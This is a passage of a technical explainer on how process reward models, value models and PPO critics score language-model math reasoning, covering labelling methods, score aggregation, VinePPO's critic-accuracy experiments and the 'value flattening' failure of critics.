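# How process reward models and value models for language-model reasoning generalize across domains, difficulty levels and solution styles

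## What step verifiers and value models estimate

Process reward models and value models are neural networks that score a language model's reasoning while it is still under way. A process reward model (PRM), or step verifier, scores each step of a written solution. A value model predicts from a partial solution whether the language model will reach a correct answer. Researchers use these scores to choose among candidate solutions, to steer a search, and to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and an algorithm raises the probability of those with higher rewards. Most of this work is on mathematics, because a program can compare a final number with a known answer.

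Step verifiers and value models learn from a limited set of solutions, and people then apply them to other subjects, harder problems and solutions written in other styles. Whether a score stays accurate in these new settings depends partly on which quantity it estimates, and researchers have used the same names for rather different quantities.

### A solution as a sequence of states

An invented problem will serve as the running example:

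> A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 30 rolls and shares the rest equally among 3 neighbours. How many rolls does each neighbour get?

The problem resembles those in GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A good solution has three steps: 4 × 12 = 48 rolls, 48 − 30 = 18 rolls left, and 18 ÷ 3 = 6 rolls for each neighbour.

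The policy is the language model that writes the solution. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers usually treat each line or paragraph as a step. The state is the problem plus everything the policy has written so far. Adding a given step to a state always produces the same next state. Feeding an earlier state's text back to the policy restores that state. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) points out that few reinforcement learning environments allow this.

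Suppose that a finished solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer is 6 and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is the expected final reward if the policy continues from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r(s_T)\mid s_t\,\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s_t the state after t steps, s_T the finished solution and r its reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, value is simply the policy's chance of success. Nobody can compute it exactly, since the possible continuations are far too many, but sampling gives an estimate. The Monte Carlo (MC) value is the success rate of K continuations drawn from the same state:

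$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r^{(k)}$$

If the true chance of success is p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1−p)/K). It is largest when p is one half.

| Continuations (K) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

In experiments on critics, Kazemnejad and colleagues used 9 continuations per state by default during training and 256 to establish a reference value. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, used 20 to establish their reference value.

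### Where the scores come from

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete solution. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a separate network to predict the label. The network output a probability after every token, and they described it as a token-level value function. It eventually outperformed a version that predicted only at the end. ORMs and value models are therefore closely related, since the same outcome labels can train a network to judge a finished solution or, if it makes predictions midway, to forecast whether the final answer will be right.

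PRMs need a label for each step, and the direct way to get one is to ask people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Steps before the marked one were labeled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". This produced 9,856 step labels. In 2023, OpenAI released PRM800K, which has 800,000 human step labels on solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Its annotators rated steps as good, neutral or bad.

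Human labelling at that scale is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and had a language model complete each partial solution eight times. Their soft label is an MC value, the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. Their hard label is 1 if any completion reaches it and 0 otherwise. They trained their PRM on about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, using hard labels mainly for convenience.

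A hard label loses much of the information about the value. If the chance of success from a state is p, the label is 1 whenever at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is 94% at p = 0.3 and almost 100% at p = 0.8. A network trained on such labels learns to separate hopeless states from the rest, but learns little about the difference between a fair chance and a good one. This may help with finding errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) tested stricter cut-offs, which required more of the eight attempts to succeed before a step counted as correct, and the resulting PRMs were worse at both choosing solutions and locating mistakes.

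The critic is the value model used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Practitioners often build a critic from a copy of the policy, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a value head, which outputs a single number. Training minimises the squared gap between that number and the reward the solution eventually earned:

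$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat V_\phi(s_t)-G_t\right)^2\right]$$

V̂_φ(s_t) is the critic's prediction, T the number of tokens and G_t the reward still to come. Since the reward arrives only at the end, G_t is the same for every state in a solution. When the policy answers 6, every partial solution has the target 1, including any that contain a blunder. The mean of the targets minimises squared error, so with unlimited data the critic's prediction would converge on the value. In practice, almost every partial solution occurs only once, with one outcome, so the critic has to infer the probability of a correct answer from other partial solutions that look similar. It therefore has to generalize even when the subject and difficulty stay the same.

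Some implementations use a target that mixes the final reward with the critic's own later predictions. Chen and colleagues give the general form, in which a parameter λ sets the mixture. When λ = 1 and later rewards are not discounted, the target is again the final reward.

### Correctness, value and progress

Whether a step is correct, whether the policy will succeed from the resulting state, and whether the step improved the policy's chances are separate matters. The quantity for the last of them is the advantage, defined as how much better a step is than the policy's average step from the same state:

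$$A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

Here a_t is the step and s_{t+1} is the state it leads to. This form holds because the current state and step determine the next state, and no reward is given before the end.

The table gives invented values for five steps that a hypothetical policy might write. The policy solves the baker problem in 70% of attempts, so the problem's value is 0.70. The first three steps come directly after the problem, and the last two come after "4 × 12 = 48 rolls".

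| Step | Correct? | Value afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 12 = 48 rolls" | Yes | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| "30 rolls are two and a half trays" | Yes | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| "4 × 12 = 46 rolls" | No | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| "We need the number of rolls per neighbour" | Yes | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "48 − 30 = 18 rolls are left, half the batch" | No | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The remark about two and a half trays is true, and a careful solver can finish from it. One and a half trays remain, so each neighbour gets half a tray, or 6 rolls. But this policy often makes mistakes with fractions or gives its answer in trays. The product 46 is wrong, but it leaves 16 rolls for 3 neighbours, which does not divide evenly, and in some continuations the policy goes back and recomputes. Both steps have a value of 0.30, so a perfect value model would give them the same score. In the last row, the remark about half the batch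 is false, since 18 of 48 is three eighths, but nothing later depends on it. The value rises despite this error because the subtraction moves the solution forward.

Labelling rules treat these cases differently. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule for annotators, the false remark about half the batch is a major mistake because the information is incorrect, and every later step is also labelled "incorrect". Math-Shepherd's hard label would almost certainly mark the same remark as good, and would mark "4 × 12 = 46" as good about 94% of the time. Under the labelling instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, a step can be good even if its direction turns out to be wrong, as long as it is accurate and reasonable to try. The remark about trays could therefore be labelled good despite its low value.

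Models called PRMs can therefore estimate different things. Chen and colleagues describe PRMs as mainly verifying whether reasoning is correct. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes PRMs trained on automatic labels as predictors of future success, much like value functions. Each description fits the models trained in that way. Zhang and colleagues draw the distinction most firmly. They argue that a PRM should evaluate whether the current step is correct, that a value model should forecast the outcome, and that training a PRM on MC labels mixes in the principles of value models.

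They also tested how the choice of labels affects a PRM. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once by MC estimation and once with a large language model as judge, and trained a PRM on each set. They trained a third PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating the earliest error in a solution, the average scores were 40.1 for MC labels, 46.5 for judge labels and 56.5 for human labels. The order reversed when the same PRMs chose one of eight solutions, with average accuracies of 65.9% for MC labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. These last differences are small, and the human-labelled set contained fewer and different solutions, so only the comparison between MC and judge labels holds the data fixed. In that comparison, the PRM trained on judge labels was better at locating errors but slightly worse at choosing correct answers.

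These quantities may not always differ so visibly. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human labels of step correctness than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They warned that this might be specific to GSM8K. In short arithmetic problems, an error usually makes the final answer wrong, and recognising incorrect arithmetic may be easier for a network to learn than predicting when a solution with an error will still reach the right answer.

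Unlike the correctness of "4 × 12 = 46", value also depends on which policy finishes the solution. A much stronger policy might recover from every row of the table, and all five values would then approach 1. Setlur and colleagues point out that advantages also depend on the policy. A very capable policy succeeds whether or not a step helped, and a very weak one fails either way, so neither policy's advantages show which steps made progress. The researchers recommend measuring progress with a separate "prover" policy that is neither too strong nor too weak relative to the policy that writes the steps.

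The paper argues for progress over value because a search can keep only a limited number of candidates. In its example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising state, and another raises it by 0.20 from a less promising one. A search that keeps only the highest values retains the harmful step and drops the helpful one. Search guided by scores that include progress was more than 8% more accurate than selecting among complete solutions with an ORM. That comparison changes both the search procedure and the score, but the paper also reports that adding progress outperformed the usual method of using value alone.

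Progress is harder to measure than value because it is the difference between two estimated values, both of which are uncertain. The opening step of the baker solution has an advantage of +0.10. With nine continuations from each state, the estimate of that advantage has a standard error of about 0.20. With 256 from each, the standard error falls to about 0.04.

### From step scores to decisions

To compare whole solutions, a user of a PRM must combine each solution's step scores into one number, commonly the last score, the minimum or the product. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97, and another has 0.85 for all three steps. The first ranks higher by last score (0.97 against 0.85), but the second ranks higher by minimum (0.85 against 0.60) and by product (0.61 against 0.55). The product also penalises length, since twenty steps at 0.97 each give 0.54, while five give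 0.86.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the rule for combining step scores should depend on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that its step is correct, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest is reasonable, because one bad step can ruin a solution. An MC-trained score already accounts for the steps still to come, so multiplying scores of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98 counts the same doubt repeatedly. The last score contains the most information. In their experiments, the last score worked better for MC-trained PRMs, while the minimum or product worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to two public models, taking the last score from Skywork's PRM, which estimates success, and the minimum from Qwen's, which locates the first error.

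Practice has been less consistent. Wang and colleagues used the minimum step score for Math-Shepherd, although its labels come from sampled outcomes. The choice can also matter very little. For one small policy, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40.7% with the last score and 40.6% with the product.

The simplest use of a solution score is best-of-N, which samples N solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Only the ranking of solutions to the same problem matters, so a verifier that rates everything 0.1 too high does no harm. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A weighted variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

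Guided search uses the scores while solutions are still being written. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes beam search, in which the policy proposes several next steps, the PRM scores them, and only the highest-scoring ones are continued. Lookahead search first lets the policy write a few steps further and uses the PRM's score at that point. Both methods choose which unfinished solutions to continue, and the one with the highest correctness score may not have the highest value score.

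A PRM can also supply the reward in training. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a reward from Math-Shepherd after each step, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. When an ORM supplied a reward only at the end of each solution, accuracy reached 81.8%. Training needs a more reliable scorer than selection does, because it shifts the policy towards whatever text scores well.

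PPO also uses the critic's score as a baseline. It credits a step with the difference between what followed and what the critic predicted. In the baker example these differences are often 0.10 or less, so a modest error in one of two neighbouring predictions can make a step's credit negative when it should be positive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a critic. As Yang, Fu and colleagues explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. This avoids training a second network about as large as the policy, but it gives every step in a solution the same credit.

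### Tests and shifts

Experiments on these models use several tests, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. For critics, the most direct test is the average absolute gap between predicted value and MC value. The MC value has sampling error, so when it is estimated from 20 continuations, even a perfect critic would show an average error of about 0.09 on states where the true chance of success is one half. A ranking test avoids some of this problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from one state and checked whether the step the critic rated highest was also the one with the highest MC value. Choosing at random would succeed one time in five. A critic that predicted 0.1 above the MC value for every step would have an average error of 0.1 but would still pick the right step every time.

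Tests of a PRM's correctness check whether it can find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. Best-of-N gain measures how much more often the PRM's chosen solution out of N has the right answer than a majority vote among the same N does. The highest possible best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions has the right answer. A verifier can score well on best-of-N while overlooking bad reasoning, because a flawed solution with the right answer counts as a success.

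Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is used on, takes three main forms in this work. A change of subject, say from arithmetic to law, changes what counts as a mistake and what knowledge is needed to spot it. Greater difficulty lowers the policy's chance of success even after correct steps. If the policy succeeds from a correct partial solution only once in twenty attempts, all eight of Math-Shepherd's continuations will fail about two times in three, and the correct step will receive a negative label. A change of style can introduce long reasoning traces in which a model writes "4 × 12 = 46", checks the product and retracts it a line later. A rule that marks everything after the first mistake as incorrect will also mark the retraction as incorrect.

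Under any of these shifts, the score still predicts some label, and Yang and colleagues describe learned scores in general as proxies for the intended objective. How much can we infer from a high score about whether a solution, or a policy trained on such scores, serves the objective the label was meant to represent?

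## Testing a PPO value network against repeated sampling

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the predictions of PPO critics with reference values from 256 sampled continuations per state. They also trained policies with an algorithm of the same name, which replaces the critic with a smaller amount of sampling.

The experiments used two open models pretrained on mathematics, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. Each model was trained separately on GSM8K and on the harder MATH, first by imitating written solutions and then by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. Each reinforcement-learning run went through the training problems eight times and sampled eight solutions per problem each time, for a total of 64 per problem.

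A comparison with a poorly tuned critic would show little, so the researchers first searched widely for good PPO settings and then used the same settings for VinePPO. At the start of each reasoning step, VinePPO uses the MC value from nine continuations. The policy never trains on these continuations.

### The size and position of the critic's errors

The most detailed results are for DeepSeekMath on MATH. The critic's predictions differed from the reference values by 0.11 on average, while estimates from nine continuations differed by 0.03. The critic also erred systematically, often giving high values to states from which the policy almost never succeeded and low values to states from which it usually succeeded.

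Kazemnejad and colleagues also counted how many predictions fell within 0.05 of the reference. The critic started low and gradually rose to 65%, while sampling stayed between 70% and 90% throughout training. This margin is strict for sampling, because nine continuations can only produce multiples of one ninth. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates, 0.44 and 0.56, both miss. If it is 0.8, the estimate falls within the margin only about 30% of the time. Sampling can reach 70–90% overall only if most states have values close to 0 or 1, where nearly all continuations end the same way. The critic therefore missed at least a third of the states, even though most states had a nearly certain outcome.

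The critic came closer to the reference than the baselines of two methods without a critic. GRPO's group average was off by 0.15. RLOO, a similar method, averages only the other solutions in the group, and its baseline was off by 0.18. But an average over seven other attempts has a standard error of 0.19 when the policy succeeds half the time. The critic could therefore beat these baselines by estimating each problem's difficulty with less noise, without learning anything about individual steps.

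The critic's error also grew as a solution went on, and late in training it ranged from roughly 0.06 to 0.10. The error of the sampled estimates stayed below about 0.03 and shrank towards the end of the solution, because the policy has fewer ways to finish a solution that is mostly written.

Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization for early states, which resemble its training data, but fails to generalize to later states, which are more varied. The training schedule makes this plausible. Over a full run, the critic is trained on 64 outcomes for each problem statement, but usually on only one for a state halfway through a solution. An experiment with sampling temperature, which controls how varied the policy's text is, is also consistent with this explanation. PPO's training diverged at the highest of three temperatures, whereas VinePPO learned faster at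 higher temperatures.

Even without memorization, the error would grow with position if the critic ignored the solution entirely. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time and the critic predicts 0.5 at every state. That prediction is right at the start. By the last line, the answer is nearly certain to be right or wrong, so the true value is close to 1 or 0 and the prediction is off by almost 0.5. The two explanations could both be true, and the error curve alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

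### Ranking five possible next steps

An inaccurate critic might still rank the best of several steps first. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this by ranking five possible next steps, using the reference values to decide which was best. For most of the training period they show, the critic's accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing, and it improved only slightly. Sampling identified the best step with consistently high accuracy.

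PPO never chooses among candidate steps this way, but a critic that cannot distinguish good continuations from bad ones provides little information for assigning credit to steps.

This result seems to conflict with another measurement of the same critics. Researchers commonly judge a value network by its explained variance, the share of the variation in a target that the predictions account for:

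$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sum_g (v_g-\hat v_g)^2}{\sum_g (v_g-\bar v)^2}$$

Here v_g is the target for state g, v̂_g is the critic's prediction, and v̄ is the average target over all states. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always predicts v̄. The PPO critics reached 0.7–0.9 across the tasks, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign that the critics were well trained.

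The formula pools states from all problems, which differ greatly in difficulty. In a hypothetical example, a policy has five possible next steps on an easy problem and five on a hard one, and the critic gives every step its problem's average value.

| Problem | True values after the five steps | Critic's prediction for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.82, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18 | 0.10 |

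The critic gives all five steps of a problem the same score, so picking the best step from its scores is a guess that will be right one time in five. Its explained variance is still high because the values within each problem have a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the two problems' averages are 0.80 apart. The squared prediction errors add up to 0.027 and the squared distances from the overall average of 0.50 add up to 1.627, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.027/1.627, or about 98%. The average error is only 0.04, and six of the ten predictions are within 0.05 of the true value.

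The same critic can therefore have high explained variance and rank responses at chance level. The measured values of 0.7–0.9 allow this even more easily than the example does. If 10–30% of the variation lay within problems, a critic that predicted only each problem's average would score in that range. The real critics probably captured somewhat more than that. In a later experiment with a different model, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that critics could distinguish successful responses from failed ones, while their predictions changed comparatively little within each response.

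The meaning of an explained variance also depends on the target. The appendix to *VinePPO* computes it against the reference values, which are averages over many continuations. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, computes it against the outcomes of individual attempts, which are partly random, so even a perfect critic cannot predict them all. In the example above, a perfect critic would have an explained variance of about 0.65 against single outcomes, and the critic that predicts only the two averages would have 0.64. The same value can therefore come from an excellent critic under one definition and a mediocre one under the other, and neither definition measures ranking well.

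### Whether near ties explain the ranking result

Most steps in these solutions hardly change the policy's chance of success. In a complex-number problem that Kazemnejad and colleagues use as an example, the chance starts at 0.4, stays there after an introductory sentence, rises to 1.0 when the policy correctly expands a product, and doesn't change after that. If five candidate steps all have the same true value, random differences among the 256 continuations decide which one counts as best, and even a perfect critic would be right only one time in five. Near-chance ranking could therefore result from ties between steps rather than from a poor critic.

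Sampling succeeded on the same candidates, which is evidence against this, because nine continuations cannot reliably detect small differences. Suppose four steps each have a value of 0.5 and a fifth is better. The table gives the probability that sampling nine continuations from each step will identify the fifth as the best, with ties broken at random.

| Lead of the best step | Probability of picking it |
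|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.10 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.40 | 92% |

High accuracy with nine continuations suggests that the candidates' values often differed substantially. Smaller differences would be enough for values near 0 or 1, because sampling is less noisy there.

Exact ties are a more serious difficulty. If the policy succeeds in all 256 continuations from each of five steps, it will almost certainly succeed in all nine of VinePPO's continuations too, so both estimates give all five steps a score of 1.0. A program that breaks ties by taking the first item would then choose the same step both times and record a success for sampling. The critic's five predictions would differ slightly for no good reason, so its choice would match one time in five. *VinePPO* states no rule for ties, so they may have raised the score for sampling and lowered the critic's, which makes the size of the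 gap in this test uncertain.

A newer experiment reduces the problem by leaving out the smallest changes. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of neighbouring points in solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base, a different open model, and checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the MC value. A standard critic was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting only changes with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 raised its accuracy to 51.2%. That threshold is low, so some noise remains, but removing many near ties should have helped more than this if they were the main cause of the critic's poor score.

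The ranking test covers only DeepSeekMath on MATH, but errors by position are available for all four combinations of model and dataset. These errors differ more between models than between datasets. By the last checkpoint, the error of DeepSeekMath's critic was at most about 0.10 at any point in a solution on either dataset, while that of RhoMath's critic still reached about 0.20 on MATH and 0.25 on GSM8K. Each critic starts as a copy of its policy, so RhoMath's critic was also the smaller network. It remains unknown whether either critic could rank steps on GSM8K, where solutions are shorter and the larger policy usually succeeds.

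### Training without the critic

If the critic's errors harm training, more accurate value estimates should produce a better policy. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each policy solved in one attempt.

| Model and dataset | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
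| DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

Replacing the critic with sampling raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.9 percentage points. On each dataset, the gain was larger for RhoMath, whose critic had larger errors. VinePPO's policies also did better on test problems than PPO's at the same training accuracy, so a closer fit to the training set doesn't fully explain the improvement.

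PPO and VinePPO used the same policy, reward, number of attempts and settings, so comparing them is much cleaner than comparing unrelated algorithms. But some of VinePPO's gain may come from two differences other than the accuracy of the values. VinePPO gives every token in a step the same credit, whereas PPO's critic makes a prediction at each token. VinePPO also skips steps whose estimated advantage is zero, which Kazemnejad and colleagues think avoids unnecessary changes to the policy.

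A further experiment with RhoMath kept the step-level credit and varied only the number of continuations per state. With one, three and nine continuations, accuracy was 19.9%, 21.2% and 23.0% on MATH, and 50.1%, 51.9% and 53.4% on GSM8K. Using more continuations made the value estimates less noisy, which led to better policies on both datasets.

Even estimating values from a single continuation matched PPO's trained critic on GSM8K and beat it by 1.8 points on MATH. One continuation can only give a value of 0 or 1, so at a state with an even chance of success the estimate is always wrong by 0.5. But sampling errors fall in both directions and tend to cancel over many states, while a critic that consistently overrates one kind of state pushes the policy in the same wrong direction each time.

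The critic may still have been useful. PPO outperformed GRPO, which does not distinguish between steps, by 0.3 to 6.4 points in all four cases. Part of that lead could come from a critic that estimates each problem's difficulty well. Tuning could also explain part of it, since the researchers chose the shared settings for PPO and adjusted GRPO's settings less extensively.

Sampling made each training step slower but saved time overall because VinePPO needed fewer steps. On MATH, an average step took 380 seconds instead of 80 for RhoMath and 583 instead of 312 for DeepSeekMath. To reach PPO's best accuracy, VinePPO needed nine times fewer steps and a third of the time for RhoMath, and 2.8 times fewer steps and about two thirds of the time for DeepSeekMath. It also avoided storing and training a second network, which takes 112 gigabytes of memory for the 7-billion-parameter model. These savings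 depend on solutions being short enough to complete many times. The test runs capped solutions at 1,024 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often write.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, applied their own implementation of VinePPO to a different task, finding a path through a small graph. They compared it with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, so the comparison measures the benefit of sampled values, not the quality of a critic. When the initial policy succeeded about 20% of the time, VinePPO needed fewer training iterations, though each took roughly five times as long. On a larger graph that the policy never solved, VinePPO learned nothing. Every continuation failed, so all estimated values and advantages were zero, as they would have been with a critic that matched those estimates exactly.

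## Critics that predict an average instead of tracking steps

A critic that gives every partial solution to a problem the same value cannot rank candidate next steps, but it can still have high explained variance. Kazemnejad and colleagues' critics nearly matched this combination of failed ranking and high explained variance. In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared a critic's predictions with each problem's average reward, and Li and colleagues measured how much a critic's predictions change within a response.

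### Comparing a critic with the problem's average

Chen and colleagues built the State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB), a set of partial solutions with reference values. They generate solutions with a fixed policy, pick states at random from within them, and use 20 new continuations from each state to determine its reference value. An estimator's score is the average absolute difference between its estimates and the reference values. The benchmark covers mathematics, science, general questions and programming, and includes only problems that the policy solves between 10% and 80% of the time.

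The researchers mainly tested the critic on about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 states, using only problems whose solutions introduce more than four new numbers. The policy and critic both started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The researchers trained only the critic, so the values it had to learn stayed fixed. This makes the task easier than in ordinary PPO, where the policy keeps changing.

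The baseline was GRPO's group average, taken here over 40 attempts at each problem.

| Estimate | Error, mathematics | Error, science |
|---|---|---|
| Problem's average reward | 0.164 | 0.215 |
| Critic on unseen data | 0.161 | 0.220 |
| Critic after training on the test data | 0.152 | 0.198 |

On unseen data, the critic's error was 0.003 lower than that of predicting the average in mathematics and 0.005 higher in science. Training on the test data helped little. The mathematics figures are for critics trained on the final reward alone (λ = 1). When the target also included the critic's own later predictions (λ = 0.95), the errors rose to 0.169 on unseen data and 0.158 after training on the test data.

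Even a perfect critic would show some error, because the reference values are themselves estimates from 20 sampled continuations. A single continuation's error gives an estimate of this amount. If a state's true value is p, one outcome of 0 or 1 differs from the reference by 2p(1−p) on average. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, this error was 0.194 on the number-heavy problems, so p(1−p) averaged about 0.097. With that much noise, a perfect critic's error would be roughly 0.06 at most. Noise in the references explains only a small part of the critic's error of 0.161. It also explains little of the 0.164 error from predicting each problem's average, so states do differ in value from that average, and the critic had something to learn.

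The comparison on unseen data puts the critic at a disadvantage, because the average comes from 40 finished attempts at the same problem, while the critic has to judge an unfamiliar problem's difficulty from its text. A critic could follow the steps better than a fixed average can and still have the same error because it misjudges difficulty. The critic's predictions after training on the test data are better evidence of a collapse to the average. Chen and colleagues found that these predictions clustered tightly around each problem's average. Predictions on unseen data were more spread out around the average, which the researchers attribute mainly to errors by an undertrained critic.

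The critic hadn't memorized how each attempt ended, either. If it had, its error would have been close to that of a single continuation, about 0.19, and many of its predictions would have been far from the average.

These results also fit the possibility that Kazemnejad and colleagues' critic beat GRPO's eight-attempt average mainly because it estimated each problem's difficulty with less noise. An average over 40 attempts has less than half as much sampling error, and the critic's lead almost disappeared against that baseline. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and problems were different.

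### Finding more information in the same attempts

The critic may fail to track steps because the outcomes of 40 attempts contain too little information about the intermediate states. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of estimating values from finished attempts without training a critic or sampling further continuations.

Numca treats numbers as milestones. It groups partial solutions to the same problem by the set of numbers they contain, and uses each group's average final reward as the value of the partial solutions in it. In the baker problem, attempts that have just reached 48 would form one group and attempts that have reached 46 another. If most of the first group ended correctly and most of the second did not, the first group would get a much higher value.

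Hista replaces numbers with the policy's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally for each token. To compare two partial solutions, Hista matches each token of the longer one to the most similar token in the shorter one and adds up the distances. It then averages the final rewards of the closest partial solutions, giving more weight to closer ones. Matching tokens by position instead of similarity raised the error from 0.142 to 0.208.

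The next table gives errors for a policy with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows the error of sampling two new continuations from each state.

| Domain | Problem's average | Critic trained on the test data | Numca | Hista | Two continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-heavy mathematics | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| General mathematics | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.194 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
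| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.188 |
| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.119 | 0.113 |

The science errors for the average and the critic are identical to those in the previous table, so both sets probably come from this larger model.

Numca was the most accurate method on number-heavy problems but hardly differed from the average in science, where solutions contain few useful numbers. Hista beat the critic in all five domains and was about as accurate as two new continuations. The finished attempts therefore contained more information about intermediate states than the critic had extracted. Hista has an advantage, though, because it can look up other attempts when it makes an estimate, while this critic had to store what it learned in its weights. Some newer critics also take other attempts as input, or write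 out their reasoning before they give a score.

Chen and colleagues also prove that Hista's bias is no larger than the average's. But the proof assumes most of what needs to be shown, namely that the similarity weights move the estimate towards the true value without overshooting too far, so the measured errors are stronger evidence than the proof.

Both methods include an attempt's own outcome in the rewards they average. If no other attempt resembles it, its states all get a value close to that outcome. The researchers acknowledge that, as a result, the first distinctive step in a successful attempt gets most of the credit and later steps get little, even if they were necessary. This may be one reason better value estimates brought only modest gains for the policy. Adding Hista to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changed average accuracy in mathematics by between −0.4 and +2.3 percentage points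 across ten models, with nine improving.

### Value flattening within a response

Li and colleagues describe a closely related failure they call value flattening, in which the critic's predictions stay nearly level while MC values change sharply within a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with PPO on mathematics problems, allowing responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They then estimated the value at 19 evenly spaced points in each of 64 responses. Each estimate used 128 to 256 continuations, which makes the sampling error about 2.5 to 3.6 times smaller than with the 20 used in SVEB.

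Between neighboring points, the MC values rose or fell by widely varying amounts, but most of the critic's changes were close to zero, and some went in the wrong direction. In one example from Wang and colleagues' work on TPPO, the MC value dropped while a PPO critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Li and colleagues found flat predictions in correct and incorrect responses and at several stages of training. They chose the individual curves they show for their large changes in MC value, so the curves illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

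*SPPO*, another 2026 paper on PPO for long reasoning, contains similar plots, in which the critic's predictions for correct and incorrect responses separate only near the end.

During training, Li and colleagues' critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, while a shrinking share of the variation in its predictions lay within responses. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that their critic gave nearly the same value to all attempts at a problem, because Li and colleagues measured the separation across whole batches, which mixed responses to many problems. A critic that estimated only each problem's difficulty would do well on that measure, as it would on explained variance.

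Li and colleagues also tested a critic on FrozenLake, a game with much simpler states. An agent must cross a grid of slippery ice to reach a goal while avoiding holes, and its moves do not always go as intended. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from there. As they enlarged the grid while keeping the training settings the same, the critic's predictions varied less from square to square and agreed less with the true values.

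This shows that flattening doesn't require language. But it doesn't isolate maze size as the cause, because spreading the same amount of training over more squares leaves less data for each one, and success becomes rarer if the goal is further away.

### How the squared loss rewards flat predictions

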